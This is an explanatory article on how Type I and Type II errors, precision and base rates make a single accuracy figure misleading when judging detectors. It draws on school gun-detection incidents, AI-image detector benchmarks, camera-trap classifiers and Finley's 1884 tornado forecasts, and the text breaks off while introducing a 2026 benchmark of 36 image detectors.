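# Type I and Type II errors in detector evaluation: why one accuracy figure can mislead

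## The two ways a detector can be wrong

A detector is a classifier that answers either positive, meaning that a target is present, or negative, meaning that it is absent. Spam filters are detectors, and so are programs that search mammograms for tumours, photographs for faces, or pictures for signs that an image generator made them. A detector can be wrong by answering positive when the target is absent, which is a false alarm, or Type I error, or by answering negative when the target is present, which is a miss, or Type II error. Developers often sum up a detector in one number, its accuracy, which is the share of all cases that it gets right. Accuracy counts both errors as equally bad, although their consequences are usually quite different.

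### One gun detector, two incidents

Both kinds of mistake made news in the United States in 2025, and both involved the same product. Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches footage from ordinary surveillance cameras for visible firearms. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the software estimates how likely it is that an object is a threat, Omnilert's staff review whatever passes a set threshold and send alerts on to school officials, and the officials decide whether to involve the police.

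On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then shot himself. The school's Omnilert system was running but did not detect his gun. Musa reports two explanations in CNN's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*. District officials said that the gunman was too far from the cameras. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said that the gun was not visible to the cameras and that the software had not malfunctioned. According to Gizmodo, the system did detect the guns of the police officers who responded.

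On 20 October the same product flagged a gun that did not exist. Taki Allen, 16, had a crisp packet outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. In the timeline published by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 p.m., and school safety staff and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's resource officer, and the first police officer arrived at 7:23. Police handcuffed and searched Allen and found no weapon, according to BBC News' *Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun*. The Banner reported that Maryland's inspector general for education later attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, rather than to the packet alone.

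The Kenwood alert was a false alarm, whatever set it off, because there was no gun. Omnilert said its system had "operated as designed", since it had flagged a possible threat and sent it to people for checking. A system can operate as designed and still raise a false alarm. No practical detector avoids false alarms altogether, which is why people check its alerts.

Antioch is harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as a case, which is a general problem. If the case is the school on that morning, a gun was in the building and no alarm came in time, so the system missed it. If the cases are the stretches of video that the software examined, then on Omnilert's account the gun appeared in none of them, and giving no alarm was correct. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) quotes Omnilert's vice president of marketing as saying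 that there were cameras at the location, but that the gunman did not brandish the weapon in view of any camera running gun detection. The company now recommends enabling detection on every eligible camera where feasible. A student whom the gunman injured sued Omnilert in May 2026, accusing the company, as Matthews reports, of disclosing too little about camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility. No court has established those allegations.

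A parent who asks how often the system catches a gun probably means a gun anywhere in the school. A developer who tests the software on clips with a gun in plain view is measuring something narrower. The developer could truthfully report a very high detection rate for a system that would still have given no warning at Antioch.

The target also needs a definition. The alerts for police officers' guns were correct if the target is any firearm, but useless if the target is an attacker. An alert for a replica pistol would be wrong under the first definition but could be useful under the second, since an attacker may carry a replica.

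### The four outcomes

Once evaluators have defined the cases and the target, every case has one of four outcomes. In an invented example, a collection holds 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show a cat. A program called Detector A flags 80 of the 100 cat pictures and 45 of the other 900.

| | Cat present (100) | No cat (900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector A flags the picture (125)** | 80 detections (true positives, TP) | 45 false alarms (false positives, FP; Type I errors) |
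| **Detector A does not flag it (875)** | 20 misses (false negatives, FN; Type II errors) | 855 correct negatives (true negatives, TN) |

Engineers call this two-by-two table a confusion matrix. All the usual measures of a detector are fractions computed from the table's four counts, and they differ mainly in which cases the denominator includes.

| Quantity | Formula | Detector A |
|---|---|---|
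| Detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| False alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all cases | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 125 = 64% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 935 / 1,000 = 93.5% |

The detection rate and the miss rate always add up to 100%, because both are measured on the same 100 cat pictures. The false alarm rate is measured only on the 900 pictures without a cat, so it cannot be calculated from the other two. If we know only that Detector A finds 80% of cats, we cannot tell whether it flags 5% of the other 900 pictures or half of them.

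People often confuse precision with the detection rate. The detection rate is P(alarm | cat), the chance of an alarm given that there is a cat. Precision is P(cat | alarm), the chance that there is a cat given an alarm. For Detector A, the detection rate is 80% and precision is 64%. In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, a guide for managers of American defence and homeland security programmes, Cazares (2017) explains that developers mostly want to know what share of real targets set off an alarm, so they look at the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The operator who has to respond wants to know what share of alarms are real, which is precision. Precision falls when targets are rare, even if the detector stays the same.

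The same 45 mistakes can look small or large depending on the denominator. They are 4.5% of all the photographs, 5% of the photographs without a cat and 36% of Detector A's alarms. All three percentages are correct, so a writer who says only that "the false positives were 5%" leaves the reader to guess the denominator.

Filling in the table requires a source of truth independent of the detector. For a test set, somebody can look at all 1,000 photographs, but once a detector is in use, people tend to check only the alarms. In Cazares's imaginary example of a cargo scanner, staff open every item that causes an alarm and load the rest onto the aircraft unexamined. The operator can calculate precision from daily records but not the detection rate, because a missed item leaves no record unless something goes wrong later.

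### Where "Type I" and "Type II" come from

The terms go back to Neyman and Pearson (1933), who asked in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* what makes a statistical test good. They doubted that probability theory alone could give valuable evidence on whether a particular hypothesis is true, but argued that it could supply a "rule of behaviour". The investigator computes some quantity x from the data, rejects the hypothesis if x is larger than a fixed value, and otherwise accepts it. The rule cannot show whether a particular decision is right, but it can guarantee that, over a long run of cases, the investigator will reject true hypotheses no more than, say, once in a hundred times.

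A detector with an alarm threshold is a rule of this sort, and its error rates have the same limitation. Detector A's false alarm rate of 5% describes how often it raises an alarm across many pictures without cats. We can't determine from that rate alone whether the picture now on the screen contains a cat.

The rule can go wrong in two ways. Both involve the hypothesis under test, which Neyman and Pearson write as H₀ and statisticians now call the null hypothesis. The investigator may reject H₀ when it is true, and Neyman and Pearson called these mistakes "errors of the first kind". The investigator may also accept H₀ when some alternative is true, and they called these "errors of the second type". If H₀ is "there is no cat in this picture", then raising an alarm means rejecting H₀, so a false alarm is an error of the first kind and a miss is an error of the second.

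Neyman and Pearson numbered the errors in the order in which they dealt with them. They observed that errors of the first kind are easy to control, since the investigator can make the range of results that lead to rejection as small as desired. But tests with the same rate of wrong rejections can differ in how often they accept a false hypothesis. In one of the paper's examples, an investigator has five measurements from a population with a known mean and wants to know whether the population's spread is larger than H₀ states. Neyman and Pearson compared two criteria that each wrongly reject H₀ 1% of the time. When the true standard deviation is twice the value H₀ states, the better criterion fails to reject H₀ in 42% of samples and the other in 49%. Anyone who looked only at errors of the first kind would judge the two tests equal. The paper's central result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies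 the test that leaves the fewest errors of the second kind for a given rate of the first.

Neyman and Pearson declined to say which error is worse. They recalled a problem Laplace had considered, of how many votes a court of judges should need to convict a prisoner. Requiring more votes protects the innocent but frees more of the guilty. Which mistake is more serious depends, they wrote, on whether the punishment is death or a fine, on the danger from released criminals, and on current ethical views about punishment. Mathematics can show how to control and minimise the risks of error, but they concluded that how to strike the balance "must be left to the investigator".

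Their remark about the punishment applies fairly directly to detectors. How much harm a false alarm does depends largely on what people do when the alarm goes off. If the response at Kenwood had ended at 7:06 p.m., when the reviewers cancelled the alert, the software would have been just as wrong, but the mistake would have taken only a minute or two of a few people's time. A school district that sends armed officers to every alert therefore has reason to want a lower false alarm rate than one that first sends a staff member to look, even if both buy the same software and fear the same attack.

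### Which error is Type I depends on the null hypothesis

The null hypothesis, H₀, is the hypothesis under test, and the 1933 definition doesn't require it to be a claim that something is absent. In detection, though, people usually choose H₀ to be that the target is absent, such as no disease, no gun or no cat. With that choice, a Type I error is a false alarm and a Type II error is a miss.

In biometrics, the field that identifies people by their fingerprints, faces or irises, the null hypothesis is often that there is a match rather than that there is none. Suppose a person at a locked door claims to be an employee, and the system compares their fingerprint with the one on file. If the null hypothesis is that the claim is true, turning away the real employee is a Type I error, and letting in a stranger is a Type II error. But someone who treats the device as a detector of matching fingerprints,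 with "no match" as the null hypothesis, will call the same stranger's entry a false positive and therefore a Type I error.

The same reversal is possible with Detector A. If the null hypothesis is "there is a cat", its Type I error rate becomes 20% and its Type II error rate 5%, although the counts in the table stay the same. A claim that a product "has a Type I error rate of 5%" is therefore incomplete unless the null hypothesis is given. "False alarm" and "miss" are safer terms, but they too depend on agreement about what the detector is meant to find. A tool that sorts photographs into camera-made and AI-generated could treat either class as the positive one, and a journalist checking whether a picture is authentic may well choose differently from a platform looking for synthetic images.

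### Other fields, other names

Several disciplines developed these measures for their own purposes and named them to suit those purposes. In the table, a positive answer means "target present" or, for biometrics, "the two samples match".

| Field | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | power, 1 − β | Type I error rate, α | no standard name |
| Medicine | sensitivity | 1 − specificity | positive predictive value |
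| Machine learning | recall, true positive rate | false positive rate | precision |
| Defence | probability of detection | probability of false alarm | positive predictive value |
| Meteorology | hit rate, probability of detection | false alarm rate | 1 − false alarm ratio |
| Biometrics | 1 − false rejection rate | false acceptance rate | no standard name |

Terminology also changes within fields. Glahn (2004), in *Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification*, noted that "hit rate" and "false alarm rate" had become prominent in weather forecasting largely through the influence of signal detection methods. The book under review treated "probability of detection" as older usage, but Glahn replied that most people in atmospheric science knew that term better than "hit rate".

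Most of these synonyms are harmless, but the abbreviation FAR is ambiguous because it may stand for the false alarm rate or any of three other quantities.

Meteorologists use the term **false alarm ratio** for the share of warnings that no event follows. It equals 1 minus precision. The ratio divides the number of false alarms by the number of all alarms, while the false alarm rate divides it by the number of cases without the target. For Detector A, the ratio is 36% and the rate is 5%.

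The dispute over Kenwood shows how easily people can read too much into such a figure. Four students who sued Omnilert, the county and others in November 2026 allege that more than 99% of the alerts in Baltimore County schools were false positives. They cite the inspector general, but Matthews points out that the inspector general's finding was more specific: fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the school system over two years required anyone to notify the police. Some of the other alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Even if all of them had been mistakes, 99% would be a false alarm ratio, which is the share of alerts that were false, not the share of harmless objects that the software flags.

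The figure also describes only one stage of the process, because Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. If the two percentages apply to the same alerts, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reached the schools, and fewer than four led to a call to the police.

**False alarms per hour, per kilometre or per square kilometre.** The false alarm rate requires a count of true negatives, and sometimes there is no natural way to get one. Cazares gives the example of a system that scans a road for buried bombs ahead of a convoy. Its false alarms can be counted directly, but counting the times it correctly gave no alarm means dividing the road into sections of arbitrary length. Suppose the system raises five false alarms over ten kilometres of safe road. With ten-metre sections, the false alarm rate is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. With one-metre sections,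 it is 0.05%, although the system is the same. The count per distance is one false alarm every two kilometres in both cases. Cazares reserves the name "false alarm rate" for this sort of count, and warns that defence documents sometimes use the term interchangeably with the probability of false alarm and even with precision.

Cameras pose the same problem, since the only obvious unit of video is the single frame, and an error rate per frame can sound reassuring. Suppose a detector examines ten frames a second from each camera and wrongly flags one frame in a million. At 864,000 frames a day, it would raise almost one false alarm per camera per day. Baltimore County's system covers 9,500 cameras, according to The Banner, and on that many cameras the same hypothetical detector would raise roughly 8,200 false alarms a day. The daily number is more useful to the people who have to answer the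 alerts.

In biometrics, the **false acceptance rate** is the share of impostors' attempts that the system wrongly accepts. It is a false alarm rate if a positive result means "match", but a miss rate if a positive result means "impostor", because the detector then failed to catch the impostors it accepted. The rate also depends on whether it is counted per try or per person. If a door allows three tries before it locks, and each try by a stranger has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the rate is 0.1% per try and about 0.3% per stranger.

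## How accuracy combines the two error rates

Detector A, the hypothetical program that looks for cats in 1,000 photographs, correctly classifies 80% of the cat pictures and 95% of the others. Its accuracy is 93.5%, much closer to the second figure than the first, because 900 of the photographs have no cat.

The exact relation follows from the definition of accuracy, (TP + TN) / N, where N is the number of cases. If the prevalence is p, the test set holds p × N positive cases and (1 − p) × N negative ones. The detector flags a share of the positives equal to its detection rate, so TP = detection rate × p × N. It correctly passes over every negative that does not cause a false alarm, so TN = (1 − false alarm rate) × (1 − p) × N. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

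accuracy = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × (1 − false alarm rate).

Detector A's accuracy is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.935. Similarly, the overall error rate is p × miss rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate, or 2% + 4.5% = 6.5% for Detector A.

Accuracy is therefore a weighted average of two success rates, and the weights are the shares of positive and negative cases in the test set. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) discusses software that predicts properties such as toxicity from a compound's structure. In the paper's account, the prevalence and the number of cases describe the test set, while the two rates describe the model's performance. Those four numbers are enough to rebuild the whole confusion matrix. Accuracy combines the two rates with the prevalence, and a reader can't separate them from the accuracy alone.

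People choose those weights, often for reasons that have little to do with the detector. Grunau and Linn (2018) point out in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* that researchers running medical studies decide how many sick and healthy people to recruit, and that budget, convenience and the availability of patients influence the decision. Their example is a study of 350 patients that compared an exercise stress test for coronary disease with an angiogram, which was used as the reference. The stress test detected 60% of the patients with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. Since 65% of the patients had the disease, the accuracy was 71%. With the same two rates, the accuracy would be just under 90% if 5% of the patients had the disease, about 76% if 50% had it, and about 63% if 90% had it.

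Grunau and Linn recommend recalculating accuracy with the prevalence among the patients a doctor actually sees. The recalculated figure is useful because it gives the share of the test's results that will be correct in that clinic.

### The same detector on different test sets

If the two error rates stay fixed, accuracy changes linearly with prevalence. Detector A's accuracy is 95% when no picture shows a cat and 80% when every picture does, falling 1.5 points for each ten-point rise in prevalence. It is therefore 87.5% at 50% prevalence, 93.5% at 10% and 94.85% at 1%. Anyone who knows the accuracy at two different prevalences can extend the line to both ends to find the two error rates.

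The line slopes the other way for a detector that does better on positives than on negatives. A textbook chapter, *Classification error*, describes a hypothetical health company that commissions a program to predict who will develop high blood pressure. The company supplies records of people who developed it and matches each with a similar person (of the same age and sex, for instance) who did not, so the two groups are equal in size. A program that detects 85% of the first group and correctly clears 60% of the second misclassifies 27.5% of these people. If only 10% of the company's clients will develop the condition, the same program will misclassify 37.5% of them. The evenly split test set makes this program look more accurate than it would be in use, but it would make Detector A look less accurate.

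Accuracy can rise even when both of a detector's error rates get worse. Guesné and colleagues warn that this can happen when developers move from their own test data to someone else's. Suppose Detector A has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% on a balanced set, which gives an accuracy of 87.5%. On a harder second collection, its detection rate falls to 75% and its false alarm rate rises to 7%. If cats appear in only 5% of that collection, its accuracy rises to 92.1%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would report an improvement of almost five points.

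All these calculations except the last keep the two rates fixed while the prevalence changes. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) make similar calculations in *Performance metrics in machine learning* and caution that they cover only differences in the mix of classes between collections. Real collections usually differ in other ways too. If the set with few cats comes from a garden camera that runs at night, the cats in it are probably harder to spot. The identity still holds for that set, but it must use the detector's rates on that set.

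Sometimes researchers change the mix of positives and negatives without collecting new pictures. Programs that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina classify every pixel as vessel or not. The useful part of the photograph is a disc in the middle of a black rectangle, and about 30% of the pixels lie outside it. Fazekas and Kovács (2023) describe in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* how some researchers count these outside pixels and some don't, often without saying which. A program that classifies 94% of the pixels inside the disc correctly will score 95.8% over the whole rectangle if it gets everything outside right. The extra pixels lower the prevalence of vessels, and they also lower the false alarm rate because they are easy to recognise as non-vessel. Fazekas and Kovács examined 100 papers on this task, all using the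 same test images, and found that the papers' rankings rested on scores that were not comparable.

### Different detectors with the same accuracy

Detectors B and C are two more invented programs, tested on the same 1,000 photographs as Detector A. Detector B flags 40 of the 100 cats and 5 of the other 900 photographs. Detector C flags all 100 cats and 65 of the other 900 photographs. Each of the three detectors makes 65 mistakes, so each has an accuracy of 93.5%.

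| | Misses | False alarms | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy at 50% prevalence | Accuracy at 10% | Accuracy at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector A** | 20 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 94.85% |
| **Detector B** | 60 | 5 | 40% | 0.6% | 69.7% | 93.5% | 98.85% |
| **Detector C** | 0 | 65 | 100% | 7.2% | 96.4% | 93.5% | 92.85% |

The programs tie in accuracy only at 10% prevalence. On a balanced set, C is the most accurate and B the least, and at 1% prevalence the order is reversed, although the programs themselves haven't changed. Which one a user should prefer depends on how much harm misses and false alarms cause.

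The tie arises because accuracy counts every mistake equally, while the two groups differ in size. There are nine times as many other pictures as cats, so a one-point rise in the false alarm rate removes as many correct answers as a nine-point rise in the detection rate adds. Going from A to C raises the false alarm rate by 2.2 points and the detection rate by 20, and the effects on accuracy cancel out. Fazekas and Kovács describe the underlying problem in terms of degrees of freedom: once the numbers of positive and negative cases are fixed, two counts in the confusion matrix can still vary independently. Accuracy fixes only the sum of true positives and true negatives. On these 1,000 photographs, 66 different confusion matrices give an accuracy of 93.5%.

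Near-ties of this kind occur between real detectors. *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested existing detectors on Chameleon, a set of 14,863 real photographs and 11,170 AI-generated pictures that two human annotators had each judged to be real. After training on the same collection of images, CNNSpot reached an accuracy of 60.89% and UnivFD 60.42%, so a platform choosing between them on accuracy would be relying on a difference of about half a percentage point. CNNSpot correctly classified 99.25% of the real photographs but only 9.86% of the AI-generated pictures, while UnivFD correctly classified 41.56% of the photographs and 85.52% of the generated pictures. CNNSpot therefore missed about 10,000 generated pictures and wrongly flagged about 110 photographs, while UnivFD missed about 1,600 and wrongly flagged almost 8,700.

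Both detectors are several years old, and scores on Chameleon have risen a lot since. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 1B* (2026), a report on a commercial detector, gives an accuracy of 97.44%, with a detection rate of 95.43% and a false alarm rate of 1.06%. When accuracy is that high, two detectors with the same accuracy can differ much less in their detection and false alarm rates.

### What a bare accuracy does establish

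How much room there is can be calculated. Suppose a developer publishes only an accuracy a, and the reader knows the prevalence p in the test set. Rearranging the identity gives

detection rate = (a − (1 − p) × s) / p,

where s is the share of negative cases that the detector gets right. The reader doesn't know s, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Setting s to 1 gives the lowest possible detection rate, (a − 1 + p) / p, and setting it to 0 gives the highest, a / p. A detection rate also can't be below 0 or above 1, so

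max(0, (a − 1 + p) / p) ≤ detection rate ≤ min(1, a / p).

An accuracy of 93.5% on 1,000 photographs means 65 mistakes. If all of them are misses, the detector found 35 of the 100 cats, and if none are, it found all 100. The detection rate therefore lies between 35% and 100%. At 1% prevalence there are ten cats, and an accuracy of 99% means ten mistakes, so the detector could have found anywhere from none to all of the cats. A program that never raises an alarm would get the same score. A balanced set has 500 cats, and an accuracy of 90% means 100 mistakes. Even if every mistake is a miss, the detector found 400 cats.

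The same mistakes divided by the number of negative cases give the highest possible false alarm rate.

| Accuracy | Prevalence | Possible detection rate | Possible false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0–100% | 0–1% |
| 93.5% | 10% | 35–100% | 0–7.2% |
| 60.89% (CNNSpot on Chameleon) | 42.9% | 9–100% | 0–69% |
| 97.44% (ARCAS 1B on Chameleon) | 42.9% | 94–100% | 0–4.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 80–100% | 0–20% |

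An accuracy figure alone can be quite informative when the error rate is well below the prevalence, as it is for ARCAS 1B, because the detector must then be finding most of its targets. But if the error rate equals or exceeds the prevalence, the detector could be finding none of them. For a target present in one case in 10,000, accuracy must exceed 99.99% to rule that out. High accuracy on such rare targets does show that the false alarm rate is low, but people who buy a detector usually want to know about misses as well.

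Adding the detection rate to accuracy and prevalence is enough to calculate both error rates. If the detector with 99% accuracy at 1% prevalence has a detection rate of 70%, three of its ten mistakes per 1,000 pictures are misses. The other seven are false alarms among the 990 negative pictures, a rate of 0.7%.

When a paper prints more figures than it needs to, readers can use the identity to check them. A weighted average has to lie between the things it averages, so an accuracy higher than both the detection rate and the specificity (1 minus the false alarm rate) cannot be right. If the two rates differ, Baygin and colleagues show, the three figures together also imply the prevalence:

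p = (accuracy − specificity) / (detection rate − specificity).

Detector A's figures give (93.5 − 95) / (80 − 95) = 0.1, the correct value. When the two rates are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero, so small rounding errors make the result useless.

Fazekas and Kovács built software that looks for any confusion matrix that could have produced a paper's scores. They applied it to highly cited papers on recognising skin cancer in photographs. Of the ten they selected, seven gave enough detail for testing. Two of the seven had no inconsistencies, and three had a few that could be typing errors. The remaining two had more serious problems. One reported accuracies above both sensitivity and specificity, and its numbers did not fit the stated test set even when Fazekas and Kovács assumed that the accuracy and specificity figures had been swapped. The other had weighted its scores in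 an unusual way that made "sensitivity" identical to accuracy. Later papers had cited such scores to rank their own methods. A failed check means that the scores do not match the described set-up. Baygin and colleagues note that the experiment itself may still have been sound.

### More than two classes

Many image classifiers choose among dozens or thousands of labels, and developers usually report their top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice is correct. The derivation is the same as before. If class k makes up a share wₖ of the test images and the model labels a share rₖ of them correctly, then

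top-1 accuracy = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K,

where K is the number of classes. With two classes this is the earlier identity, since the share of negatives labelled correctly is 1 minus the false alarm rate. In general, top-1 accuracy is the average of the classes' detection rates, weighted by how common each class is in the test set.

The weights can be very uneven. North America Camera Trap Images, a standard wildlife-recognition dataset, has 3.7 million pictures from automatic cameras in 48 animal classes, and more than half show domestic cows. Liu and Burghardt (2026), in *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, capped each class at 100,000 images and held back a tenth of the remaining 816,495 for testing. Their best model had a top-1 accuracy of 99.40%, or about 490 mistakes in some 81,600 test images. It could have reached that score while misidentifying every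 image of a species with fewer than 490 test images. Six classes have fewer than 20 images each before the split, which leaves perhaps one or two for testing, so whether the model recognises those animals barely affects its accuracy.

Liu and Burghardt also tested the model on pictures of nine of the species from a different camera-trap collection, where its accuracy was 52.55%. They published the result for each species, so readers can work out how many points each contributed to the total.

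| Species | Test images | Labelled correctly | Points contributed to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia opossum | 725 | 65.79% | 14.1 |
| American black bear | 475 | 77.05% | 10.8 |
| Wild turkey | 427 | 0% | 0 |
| Red fox | 413 | 54.72% | 6.7 |
| Coyote | 344 | 87.79% | 8.9 |
| Bobcat | 333 | 61.26% | 6.0 |
| Eastern gray squirrel | 312 | 45.51% | 4.2 |
| Striped skunk | 297 | 21.55% | 1.9 |
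| Horse | 63 | 0% | 0 |

The model's overall accuracy of 52.55% does not show that it recognised no horses or wild turkeys, two of the nine species, while doing well on coyotes. Recognising every horse would have raised its accuracy by less than two points, to 54.4%, because horses are only 63 of the 3,389 pictures. Recognising every wild turkey would have added 12.6 points.

Liu and Burghardt attribute the 99.40% score partly to near-identical frames, taken in bursts, that ended up in both the training and the test data. They blame a shortage of good training pictures and the darker, more obstructed views in the second collection for the collapse in performance on horses and turkeys. The uneven weights did not cause these failures, nor do they explain the fall from 99.40%. The model called 28 of the 63 horses cows and 19 of them red deer. With many classes, each such mistake is both a miss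 for one animal and a false alarm for another, so the misclassified horses would also distort a conservationist's count of cows.

Class frequencies can also affect what a model learns. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) compares models trained on balanced and unbalanced sets of African wildlife pictures. With unbalanced training, accuracy generally rose for common species, such as impala and zebra, and fell for rarer ones, such as buffalo and warthog, typically by 5–10%. On a test set with the same uneven mix, the common species count most toward top-1 accuracy, so a developer who used that figure to choose a model would probably pick the one that is worse at finding the rarer species.

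## Classifiers that give every image the same answer

When one class is much more common than the rest, a program can reach a high accuracy by ignoring the image and naming that class every time. Such a program is useless as a detector, but its scores show how much of a published score a detector could get without examining the images.

A two-class classifier that ignores the image can follow one of three rules. The always-positive classifier raises an alarm for every image, and the always-negative classifier never raises one. The random classifier raises an alarm for each image with probability q. The first two are the random classifier with q = 1 and q = 0, so one derivation covers all three.

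Suppose a test set has N cases and prevalence p. The random rule cannot tell positives from negatives, so on average it flags a share q of each. Its detection rate and its false alarm rate are therefore both q, and the identity for accuracy gives

accuracy = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q).

Of its qN alarms, qpN are correct, so its precision is p whatever the value of q. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, 2 / (1/precision + 1/detection rate), which here equals 2pq / (p + q).

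| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always positive** | 1 | 1 | p | p | 2p / (1 + p) |
| **Always negative** | 0 | 0 | 1 − p | undefined (no alarms) | 0 |
| **Positive with probability q** | q | q | pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) | p | 2pq / (p + q) |

On the 1,000 photographs with 100 cats, the always-positive classifier has an accuracy of 10% and the always-negative classifier has 90%. A coin toss (q = 0.5) gets 50%, as it does at any prevalence. Detector A's 93.5% is therefore only 3.5 points higher than the accuracy of the always-negative classifier, which finds no cats.

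As q goes from 0 to 1, the random rule's accuracy moves in a straight line from 1 − p to p, so random guessing can't beat the better of the two constant answers. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) calculates the average scores of random rules on many common measures, and for many of them the best choice is again to answer always positive or always negative. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that no other rule that ignores the input, such as flagging every third picture, beats the best random rule on average, for any measure that doesn't depend on the order of the cases.

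A real detector can be less accurate than a classifier that gives every image the same answer. The always-negative classifier gets every negative case right and every positive case wrong. Compared with it, a detector gains one correct answer for each target it finds and loses one for each false alarm. The detector is therefore more accurate only if TP is greater than FP, which means that more than half of its alarms are correct. By the same reasoning, it is more accurate than the always-positive classifier only if TN is greater than FN.

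Detector A passes both tests on the original photographs because its 80 detections outnumber its 45 false alarms and its 855 correct negatives outnumber its 20 misses. If its two rates stay the same, it becomes less accurate than the always-negative classifier once fewer than about 5.9% of the pictures show a cat, and less accurate than the always-positive classifier once more than about 82.6% do. At 1% prevalence, it would find eight of the ten cats in 1,000 photographs and raise about 50 false alarms. Its accuracy would be about four points lower than that of the always-negative classifier, which finds no cats, but most people looking for cats would still prefer Detector A.

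### The tornado forecasts of 1884

Meteorologists had this argument long before image classifiers existed. In July 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes, which *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs. From March to May, Finley used morning and afternoon weather maps each day to judge whether conditions in each of 18 districts were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. Murphy, like Finley, treats these judgements as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado".

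| | Tornado observed (51) | No tornado observed (2,752) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast (100)** | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| **No tornado forecast (2,703)** | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. In August the journal *Science* printed a letter signed "G.", which Ebert and Milne (2022) quote in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*. The letter said that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and be right about 95% of the time. The next month G. K. Gilbert calculated from Finley's own data that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, without any study of the weather records. Gilbert thought Finley's "serious fallacy" was to treat the two forecasts as equally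 difficult when tornadoes were so rare. People now call this problem the accuracy paradox.

The gap between the two percentages is 44 forecasts, which is the difference between Finley's 72 false alarms and his 28 hits.

Finley's forecasts were nevertheless better than random guessing. Gilbert asked how many correct tornado forecasts "random prognostication" would have produced. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so if Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 1.8 of them would have come true. Ebert and Milne point out that his 28 hits were more than fifteen times as many. He caught 55% of the tornadoes and raised a false alarm on 2.6% of the other occasions, whereas the random forecasts would have had a rate of 3.6% for both. They would also have been right 94.7% of the time. By accuracy, Finley ranks above someone who guesses at random but below someone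 who never forecasts a tornado.

The monthly figures in Murphy's paper are less one-sided than the total. In the eight-hour forecasts for May, 8 of Finley's 10 tornado forecasts came true. He was right 550 times out of 558, or 98.6%, and the ignoramus would have been right 544 times, or 97.5%. In March, only 6 of his 43 tornado forecasts came true, and he was right 94.3% of the time, while the ignoramus would have been right 98.3% of the time.

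Finley also made different mistakes from the ignoramus. He missed 23 tornadoes and gave 72 false warnings, while the ignoramus would have missed all 51 and given no false warnings. Preferring the ignoramus means accepting 28 more missed tornadoes to avoid 72 false warnings, which is reasonable only if a missed tornado does less than about 2.6 times as much harm as a false warning. Ebert and Milne explain that forecasters of rare disasters generally think misses are much worse, so they forecast more events than happen. Finley forecast tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, and judging him by accuracy would have given him a reason to forecast none.

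All these figures depend on what people reported. Finley acknowledged that his reports, from just over 800 stations, were incomplete and too sparse to cover the districts. An unreported tornado would have made a correct warning look like a false alarm, or a miss look like a correct forecast of no tornado.

The philosopher Charles Peirce, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle and Gilbert each proposed a score to replace Finley's percentage. Doolittle wrote about the matter again in 1888, objecting to any averaging of the success rates of such different kinds of forecast. He wrote that Finley's arithmetic was correct and had provided "a striking and, perhaps, much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations".

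### Thirty-six detectors and a constant answer

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 36 systems detect AI-made and AI-altered pictures, using the same 100 images for each system. Because 79 of the images were fake and 21 were real, the best constant answer was "yes", whereas in Finley's data it was "no" because tornadoes were rare. The fakes included face swaps, stills from generated video and photographs partly edited with AI. The real images were ordinary selfies, portraits and snapshots. Five of the systems were commercial services, seven were general-purpose AI models that accept images, and 24 were open-source detectors.

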